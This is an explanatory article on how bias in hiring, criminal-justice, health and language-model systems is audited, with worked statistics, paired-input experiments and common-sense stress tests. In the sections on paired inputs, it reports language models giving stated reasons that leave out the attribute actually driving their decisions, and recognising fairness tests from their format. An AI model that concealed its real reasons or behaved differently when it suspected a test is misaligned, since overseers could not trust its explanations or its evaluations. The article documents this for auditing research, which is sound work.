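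The models always give the same output for the same game results, so researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, which would be impossible with human recruiters. Pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939 of them. Each of them would have received at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had really applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

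### Seven stages in Barcelona

In many organisations, software makes only some of the decisions about who gets a job. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the service assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords, then enters them into TalentClue, a commercial search platform. TalentClue returns profiles, which the analyst reviews to draw up a shortlist. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

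Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that stopped there would have found no bias. But the shortlists told a different story for better jobs:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
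| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The difference between 0.786 and 0.829 shouldn't carry much weight, even though only the lower figure breaches the four-fifths rule. Both gaps were statistically significant, and Galdón-Clavell uses the rule, which has no legal force in Spain, only as a benchmark. A ratio also doesn't show how many people a gap affects. For mid-salary jobs, about 20 fewer women were shortlisted per 1,000 considered, compared with 200 fewer Black applicants per 1,000 in the invented finance job, where the ratio was lower, but not dramatically.

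The service also matched women to vacancies that paid less. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men. The gap also appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so it isn't fully explained by women tending to work in different sectors from men.

Oddly, women did worse at the shortlisting stage but made up about half of the people hired. Employers may have favoured the women who reached their shortlists. Alternatively, the hiring figures, which are the most reassuring in the audit, may be unreliable, since Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect information on what happens after it sends a shortlist.

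An audit's result can also depend on when it is done. In 2017 the overall gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points, and by 2022 it was less than 1.3. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for both sexes over the same period, but that alone would have narrowed the gap only to about half its original size. Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining a model or deliberately changing the process, and couldn't determine whether the improvement reflected fairer treatment or a change in who was competing for the jobs.

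TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or whether anyone had tested it for fairness. Barcelona Activa's own procedures were just as hard to reconstruct. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, which keywords they chose, which profiles a search left out, or why someone was left off a shortlist. Even if the vendor had disclosed everything, the auditors could not have determined where the gap came from.

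### Why fairness criteria conflict

To tell whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, investigators need to know what happened to people after the decision. Selection rates alone are not enough. The 2016 dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score made comparing error rates between groups famous.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two people arrested for petty theft. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS rated her high risk. A 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery had stolen tools from a shop, and COMPAS rated him low risk. Two years later, the woman had no new charges and the man was in prison for another theft. The evidence of a pattern came from the records of more than 7,000 people, which showed that the false positive rate was almost twice as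 high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that its precision, the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, was similar for both races. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* showed that the mistake in ProPublica's data processing also affected the published precision figures, which are probably too high as a result.

A short derivation shows why a score usually can't satisfy both sides. In a group of *N* people, let *b* be the base rate, the share who reoffend, and let *FNR* and *FPR* be the false negative and false positive rates.

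1. The score correctly flags *N × b × (1 − FNR)* people, the reoffenders it doesn't miss.
2. It wrongly flags *N × (1 − b) × FPR* people.
3. If its precision is *P*, there are *(1 − P) ÷ P* wrong flags for every correct one. With a precision of 75%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones.
4. The number in step 2 must therefore equal the number in step 1 multiplied by *(1 − P) ÷ P*. Dividing both sides by *N × (1 − b)* gives:

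*FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − P)/P × (1 − FNR)*

Suppose that two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate. The last two terms are then the same for both groups, so the false positive rates can differ only because of the first term, the odds of reoffending. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender.

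In ProPublica's data, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Given those odds, any imperfect score with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so most of the disparity that ProPublica reported would have appeared with any such score.

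The disparity still matters to a defendant who would not have reoffended, because the false positive rate is the risk of a mistake about someone like them. A judge using a score needs to know its precision. A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it labels a Black defendant high risk, but the label would then mean something different for each race. Choosing between these options is a moral and legal question that more data wouldn't settle.

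Investigators need to know base rates before they can interpret a gap in error rates. A difference in false positive rates shows who is harmed by a system's mistakes, but it doesn't by itself show that the system treats equally risky people differently.

### When the records measure the wrong thing

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by new arrests. If a measure like this is biased, a system can pass every test based on it and still be unfair. The clearest demonstration is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The system gave each patient a risk score, and those in the top 3% were automatically considered.

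The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. They found that, among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed a similar difference.

The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. Its designers treated cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But at the same level of health, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients, in part because Black patients faced greater barriers to getting care. The model correctly learned that their care would cost less, and the hospital took this as a sign that they were healthier.

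To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The methods described above would have missed this bias. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the system chose them at a higher rate than white patients. The four-fifths rule would have flagged adverse impact on white patients. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS would also have applied here, since a given score predicted about the same cost for patients of either race. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health rather than their costs.

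Changing what the model predicted reduced the bias. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group for the model that predicted cost and 26.7% for the model that predicted chronic illnesses. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a combination of cost and health. That model reduced the bias by 84%, measured by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

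The pymetrics models raise a similar question. They learned to recommend people who played the games like an employer's current staff, but Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether such people did the job better.

### Missing attributes, unseen outcomes and unknown causes

Only 40.2% of the pymetrics applicants reported their race. Some employers didn't allow pymetrics to ask, and Bommasani and colleagues couldn't guess race from names because they didn't have the names. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions in the analysis of Black applicants. They expect that they therefore undercounted both the positions with adverse impact and the people who applied to them.

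Missing data can also distort the ratios. In the invented finance job, the software recommended 160 of 400 Black applicants. Suppose only 160 of the 400 reported their race, and the software recommended 96 of these. The records would show a selection rate of 60%, the same as for white applicants, and the bias would not appear in the data. If the people who reported their race had instead been recommended less often than the rest, the records would exaggerate the bias.

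Auditors cannot calculate a selection rate for a group that is missing from the records. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the audit found none at any stage of the process. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data before the auditors received it. The data on non-binary candidates had only 285 entries, too few for a precise estimate, though the service shortlisted them less than a third as often as men.

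Error rates can also be hard to measure because organisations often learn how a decision turned out only for the people they selected. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 600 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, the employer hires all of them, and 450 of each do well. Selection rates and precision are then equal for men and women. But if 50 of the rejected men and 250 of the rejected women would also have done well, the tool missed 10% of the good men and 36% of the good women, and the employer's records would not show this. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem because the hospital had medical records for all its patients, whether or not they got into the programme. Hiring records rarely include outcomes for rejected applicants, and neither the pymetrics data nor the Barcelona data include anyone's job performance.

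Even complete records wouldn't prove what caused a disparity. Galdón-Clavell lists three possible sources of the gap between men and women in Barcelona: the mix of candidates, TalentClue's filtering and the analysts' choices. The data don't include candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't separate these sources and makes no claim about cause.

Investigators often try to narrow down the causes of a disparity by comparing people who are alike in other respects. Angwin and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex, and still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. As Rudin objected, this kind of analysis can't show that COMPAS used race. Adjusting for too much can also hide a disparity. The Barcelona audit compared men and women within the same salary band, but a comparison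 within a band can't show that women were more likely to be matched to lower-paid jobs.

Proof of cause is likely to matter more in US courts if they adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's view that someone who sues over unequal effects must show that a specific practice produced them and that an equally effective alternative would produce less disparity. The pymetrics records come closer to meeting the first requirement than the Barcelona records do, because the recommendations came from a model without any human judgement in between. They can't meet the second, because finding out whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers as well would require knowing how pymetrics built its models and how well the people it recommended did their jobs.

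## Evidence from paired inputs that differ in one detail

An investigator who can run a system, rather than only read its records, can test for causes directly. In a paired-input test, they submit two inputs that differ in one detail, such as an applicant's name, and compare the outputs. Researchers tested human employers this way long before anyone tested language models with it.

### Identical résumés with different names

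In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. Résumés with white names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names about one for every 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

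Most advertisements received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, one résumé had a Black name and the other a white name, so the researchers could measure how better qualifications affected the gap in callbacks. The gap was wider between the stronger résumés, which brought applicants with white names nearly 30% more callbacks than the weaker ones but helped applicants with Black names less.

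Bertrand and Mullainathan explain why researchers can't tell from ordinary data on workers whether employers discriminate. Employers see things about applicants that researchers don't, so two people who look alike in the data may have looked very different to the employer. The Barcelona audit had the same problem. Assigning names to résumés at random solves it, because the two sets of résumés are then alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to record. A gap between the sets too large to be luck must then come from the names.

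An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so the economists had to compare averages across many résumés. But auditors can give both versions of one application to a language model that keeps no memory between requests. Any difference between the two outputs comes from the changed detail or from randomness in how the model generates text. Auditors can remove most of the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word each time.

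Paired inputs support only a narrow causal claim about how much the changed detail contributes to the system's output. Changing a patient's race would not have exposed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital system, because race was not one of its inputs. Decision records can reveal such bias because they show the whole gap between two groups, whatever produced it.

### McNemar's test

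Suppose an auditor gives a hiring model 1,000 résumés, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The model makes the same decision about both versions in 910 pairs, accepts only the woman in 60, and accepts only the man in 30.

McNemar's test uses only the 90 pairs in which the decision flips. If the name made no difference, each flip would be as likely to favour a man as a woman, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

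*χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)*

*b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction, so the statistic is 30² ÷ 90, or 10. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 0.16% of the time (p = 0.0016). The model accepts 30 more women than men out of 1,000, so the effect size, which the p-value does not measure, is 3 percentage points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes the differences between résumés that cause most of the variation in an unpaired comparison. If the auditor had used 1,000 women's résumés and 1,000 unrelated men's résumés, and the model had accepted 53% of the women and 50% of the men, the z-test used on decision records would have given a z-statistic of only 1.3, well below the usual threshold of 1.96.

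Now suppose the auditor tested 50 attributes, including sex. As with the hundreds of positions in the pymetrics data, each test needs stronger evidence because there are so many. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.001, and the result for sex no longer passes. The model may still respond to sex, but detecting this while testing 50 attributes takes more data. The same pattern of flips in about 1,100 pairs would have been enough.

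The test also detects only a net preference. If the 90 flips had split 45 to 45, the statistic would be zero, even though changing the name would have changed the model's decision in 9% of cases. Such a model would be unreliable without being biased towards either sex.

### An automated search for biases

Someone has to decide which details to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that does this automatically. It looks for what they call unverbalized biases, which are attributes that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a reason in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The program needs only black-box access. It works as follows:

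1. **Propose attributes.** The program sorts the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. A second language model reads these 30 texts and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. **Write the pairs.** For each attribute, another model writes two versions of an input, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or weakens it. A further model checks whether the versions differ in anything else. This check eliminated 42% of the candidate attributes.
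3. **Discard reasons the model gives openly.** The program reads the tested model's reasoning about the original inputs. It drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
4. **Test in stages.** The program starts with 20 inputs per cluster and doubles the number at each stage. At every stage it looks at the pairs whose decision flipped, drops the attribute if the model cited it in more than 30% of them, and otherwise runs McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction.
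5. **Stop early.** If the evidence is already overwhelming, the program reports a bias without using the remaining inputs. It gives up on an attribute if, after at least 25 flips, the chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

Testing the same attribute repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, so the program requires very strong evidence at the early stages and relaxes the threshold as data accumulate. Stopping early reduces the amount of testing by about a third compared with testing everything in full.

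Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were to choose candidates for interview, approve loans and admit students to university. The figures in brackets are percentage-point differences in acceptance rate between the two versions.

| Task | Inputs | Sex | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
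| Hiring | 1,336 | Five models favoured women (2.8–5.1) | Five favoured Black applicants (2.7–5.1) | One favoured Spanish speakers (4.0) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Five favoured women (1.5–2.8) | Two favoured minorities (2.0–6.0) | Three favoured proficient English (2.1–4.8), two a formal tone (3.3–4.4) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | Three favoured women (2.6–6.0) | Four favoured minorities (2.6–5.8) | None |

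Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500 applications. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason in either answer, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of all the flipped decisions.

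Someone who read only one of the answers would have found its explanation sensible. The example is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its decisions, but it also shows that auditors can detect a hidden influence without examining the model's internals.

The researchers tested the program on a model they had told to secretly favour or penalise certain attributes. The program found 85% of these planted biases and always got the direction right. It also correctly excluded every planted bias that the model stated openly. In five runs of the loan task on one model, it found a gender bias each time and a preference for proficient English four times. Some of the smaller effects are less certain. About a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd because these biases had passed a stricter test.

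A model with few reported biases may still be unfair. The program found none for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, largely because that model's responses mention applicants' demographics so often that the program discarded most of the attributes. The program counted an attribute as cited even when a response called it "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." Not every reported bias is improper. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively and leave the program's users to judge, for example, whether a lender may reward fluent English.

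### Changing a patient's race in emergency triage

Some organisations hope to avoid errors by having several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this also removes bias. They turned the records of 120 real emergency patients into short case descriptions and made versions of each that differed only in the word for the patient's race.

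Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first judged the patient independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final step combined their answers into a single urgency rating from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The researchers tested five models in four layouts each, which made 20 teams. Only one of the models, MedGemma, was designed for medicine. In one layout every copy read all the others, and in another each read only its two neighbours in a ring. The other two were a chain and a layout in which a hub passed information between the other copies.

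Before discussion, changing the patient's race from white to Black altered the urgency rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Most of these changes made the Black patient's rating more urgent, by 99 to 11 for Llama and 80 to 25 for Qwen3. After discussion, all 20 teams still rated Black patients as more urgent on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, which is equivalent to moving roughly two to seven patients in every hundred up one level.

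McNemar's test is unsuitable for the split of 99 to 11 because each model judged the same 120 patients 12 times. Many of the flips are therefore repeats, which the test would treat as independent evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report significance tests and rely instead on how consistent the direction is. The gap favoured urgency for Black patients in 57 of 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three. Their claim that every model has a layout that amplifies the bias is weaker, because they count an unchanged gap as amplified and many of the increases are tiny.

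The researchers call the effect "disparity laundering" because each team's decision looks like a neutral consensus. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version a level more urgent than the white version. The other two agreed after the first round of discussion, so the final answer was unanimous. The researchers also had two of the models write down their reasons. The decision differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

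Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting race words from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02, because the earlier ratings already reflected the patient's race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams.

The researchers had more success when they gave each copy a version of the same patient with a different race. In the layout where every copy read all the others, the gap between copies given a Black patient and those given a white one shrank by 67% to 94%, but in the chain it grew for three of the five models. A simpler remedy is to leave the patient's race out of every version. The versions are then identical, so the gap disappears, and the teams were about as accurate as before. Wang and colleagues warn that real records can contain other clues to race, which are harder to delete.

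The researchers regard more urgent triage for Black patients as a harm, because unnecessary urgency takes staff away from other patients and can lead to needless tests and admissions. These were research simulations, and no hospital used the teams to treat anyone.

### Why studies disagree about whom models favour

An earlier and widely cited audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found the opposite pattern on race. It tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are. The researchers added names to 554 résumés and selected those most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, and female-associated names in only 11.1%. Names associated with Black men fared worst. These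 percentages are shares of statistical tests, so they don't measure how large the preferences were.

Newer chatbots mostly show small preferences in the opposite direction, or none. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real US job postings, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black or white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

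Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text. That would fit the results, but they didn't test it, and a single model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023. A change in training also can't explain why researchers have disagreed about the same model. Lukk (2026) points out in *FairFund-Bench* that several groups who studied GPT-3.5 reached different conclusions about whether it favours or penalises women and minorities.

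Part of the disagreement arises because the direction of bias can depend on whether researchers ask a model to make hiring decisions or recommend salaries. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models résumés that were identical except for names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet most of them recommended paying women less, though the pay gap across all industries was under three cents in the dollar.

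Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap in favour of men. They had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, with the models acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male and female versions differed in more than sex. For instance, one man was a "technical lead", while his female counterpart was a "people manager".

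To separate these influences, the researchers made two versions of each of 300 résumés that differed only in the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models they retested still gave men higher estimates when acting as ordinary recruiters, but only one did when acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect an effect of these details, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the rest came from the descriptions.

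The format of a question can matter too. Lukk asked 14 models to judge invented appeals for financial help. When the models rated appeals one at a time, they favoured minorities, but when they ranked several side by side, they penalised some minority groups. Lukk also had them divide $10,000 among the appeals. When the appeals differed only in the claimant's name, the models usually split the money equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. When the appeals also told different stories, which made the purpose of the test less obvious, it was $121.

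Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models and compared white applicants with three other groups. After correction for multiple tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a position, about as much as any effect of race they measured. They collected enough extra data on hiring to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk found, but could not rule one out for lending or triage.

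An audit can mistake differences between applications for racial bias. In one check, researchers reworded the instructions for some hiring requests, and the models seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower than white applicants on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in that part of the experiment were on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

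Results also depend on how the auditor signals race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled that a user was Black or white with a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, then asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice. Changing the type of signal generally altered the answers more than changing the race it indicated. Some signals made GPT-5.2's legal advice more favourable to Black users, and others made it less favourable.

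Text unrelated to the applicant can also affect a model's output. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) varied the job advertisements given to six small models. The models recommended women less strongly when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Words such as "collaborative" and "supportive" partly reversed this. However, in the main comparison the job titles changed along with the vocabulary (for example, from regional director to patient care coordinator), so the effect may partly reflect stereotypes about the jobs.

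Pooling results can hide bias in these audits too, as it did in the pymetrics records. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which An and co-authors found that leading models scored Black men lower but Black women higher. An audit that compared scores only by race could miss both effects.

These explanations mean that an audit result for one model, task and type of signal may not carry over to another. A company has to test its own screening system, for example, rather than assume that it favours Black applicants because a chatbot did so in an experiment.

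### What else changes with the detail

Keita and colleagues note that a name suggests education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that responds to a Black name may be responding to an assumption about class. Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated this objection. They used birth certificates to find how educated the mothers of children with each name were, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and the number of callbacks. But they studied human employers, who may draw different conclusions from a name than a model does.

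Models may also respond to how common a name is. Wilson and Caliskan tried different ways of matching Black and white names by how often the names appear in a large collection of text. The choice of method could determine which race the models favoured in most tests.

A résumé with a woman's name differs from a nameless one both in having a name and in indicating gender. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that adding a name, whether male or female, lowered a résumé's score in some models and raised it in others. A gap between women's résumés and nameless ones in these models would not be evidence of bias against women, because men's names may have the same effect.

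Another risk is that a language model used to write test cases may accidentally make one version of a candidate seem better qualified, as Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They first generate résumés that reveal nothing about identity, then add a single characteristic, such as age or disability, with instructions not to change the qualifications. They demonstrated this method on 100 invented candidates, using a ranking model similar to those in commercial recruitment software. One of the borderline bias warnings was for the neutral résumés, which had no added characteristic, so some warnings may not reflect bias.

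### Tests and real use

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked what they had been for. When the candidates had been identical except for their names, the models said the requests were testing fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the candidates also differed in quality, they said this only 2% of the time. The models always ranked identical candidates as equal, but they also did this when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, because of the ties, the researchers learned nothing from their most carefully controlled comparison about how the models would rank people in practice.

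Realistic details can also change the result. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context.

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured decisions by real employers. Most later studies test a model on its own, with instructions the researchers wrote. In a deployed system, the same model receives the company's instructions, other software prepares its inputs, and a recruiter may overrule it, so the results may differ. A company can avoid this problem by running pairs through its complete system. Outsiders can do so only if they can submit invented cases and see the outcomes.

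Finally, paired inputs can reveal only the influence of details that someone thought to change. The program by Arcuschin and colleagues tests more details, and they used it to find preferences for Spanish speakers and formal writing that earlier researchers had not looked for. But it still tests only the details that another language model generates from 30 examples.

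## Evidence from stress tests of common sense

A paired-input test checks only whether two outputs differ, so an auditor can run one without knowing the right answer. But to find common-sense failures, the auditor needs questions that almost any adult can answer. A stress test is a set of such questions, designed to provoke a suspected kind of failure.

### How a stress test is built

Stress tests of common sense need questions that are easy for people but that models are likely to get wrong. To achieve this, most test writers include a surface cue that points to the wrong answer. In one question from BrainBench, Tang's set of brainteasers, the owner of a boat that needs repairs must choose whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The short distance suggests walking, but the owner should sail because the boat has to get to the dock.

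One wrong answer might be due to unlucky phrasing, so the tester writes variants that change the names, numbers or setting without making the question harder. The tester also asks each question several times, because answers can vary between runs. A model that is right 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of answering a question correctly ten times out of ten.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out a systematic version of this approach in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their method, CheckList, borrows from ordinary software testing and uses three types of test. The boat question can illustrate all of them:

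| Type of test | What the tester does | What the model must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Asks a simple question with a known answer | Answer "sail" |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant, such as the boat's colour | Give the same answer as before |
| Directional expectation | Changes something that should move the answer in a known direction, such as sending the owner to the dock only to buy rope | Move towards "walk" |

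The name-swapping experiments on hiring models were invariance tests. Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial software from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rates how positive a text is. Each product misjudged at least 90% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed the best-known test of common sense, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Their test consists of questions about pronouns. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and the program has to identify what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't reveal the answer, and a program that gives the same answer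 to both versions gets one of them wrong. Levesque and his colleagues also wanted to exclude questions that a program could answer from word statistics. They rejected one about women who stop taking pills because "they" are carcinogenic, since only the pills could be carcinogenic.

In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program must decide which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. Levesque and colleagues, who proposed the test, expected that a program would need knowledge of the world to do well. In 2018 Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the sentence that a language model rated more probable. This simpler method answered 63.7% of the 273 questions correctly. A year later, Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% by further training a language model called RoBERTa on a large collection of similar problems.

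By then, researchers had found that some of the questions were easier than their designers intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can answer without modeling the accident. Trichelair and colleagues counted 37 such questions. Trinh and Le's method got 83.8% of them right, but only 60.6% of the rest.

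Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a larger collection of questions, and filtered out many that could be answered from word associations. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it, compared with 94% for people. So the high score on the original questions was partly due to word associations in those questions. The designers had assumed that passing required common sense, and nobody could check that assumption until programs passed by other means.

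### The car wash question

In February 2026 a similar question spread on social media. A user tells the model that they want to wash their car and that the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single gateway, put the question to 53 of them. It gave no other instructions and made each model choose "walk" or "drive" and state a reason. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 models were right on the first run. Opper then asked every model ten more times:

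| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five consistent models were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and, surprisingly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model. The larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Some correct answers on the first run were flukes. For example, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

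Opper has a commercial interest in such results, since Wunderlich recommends its tools for giving models more context. But the company published the data from every run, and independent researchers have seen many models make the same mistake.

The survey firm Rapidata asked 10,000 people the question for Opper, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, is about as reliable as the average person. But the two figures measure different things. GPT-5's answers changed between runs, whereas Rapidata asked each person only once, so its survey can't show whether anyone would have changed their answer.

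### Whether a right answer depends on the right fact

A model may recommend driving to a car wash simply because it favours driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, without taking into account that the car has to be there. To check for this, Li and colleagues add a version in which the car isn't needed, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that considers whether the car is needed should switch to walking.

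They wrote 100 pairs of this kind. The two versions differ by only a few words, such as "couch" and "lamp", where a person could carry the lamp but not the couch. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on each answer. They then calculated each model's selectivity:

*selectivity = share of cautious answers when caution is needed − share of cautious answers when it isn't*

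The cautious answer, such as driving to the car wash, is the one that allows for the hidden constraint. A model that always answers cautiously has a selectivity of 0, although it would score 100% on an ordinary test.

| | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
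| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the experiment were needlessly cautious more often than they overlooked a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the ordinary questions but fourth once the researchers counted both versions. The human figures probably overstate people's performance slightly, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

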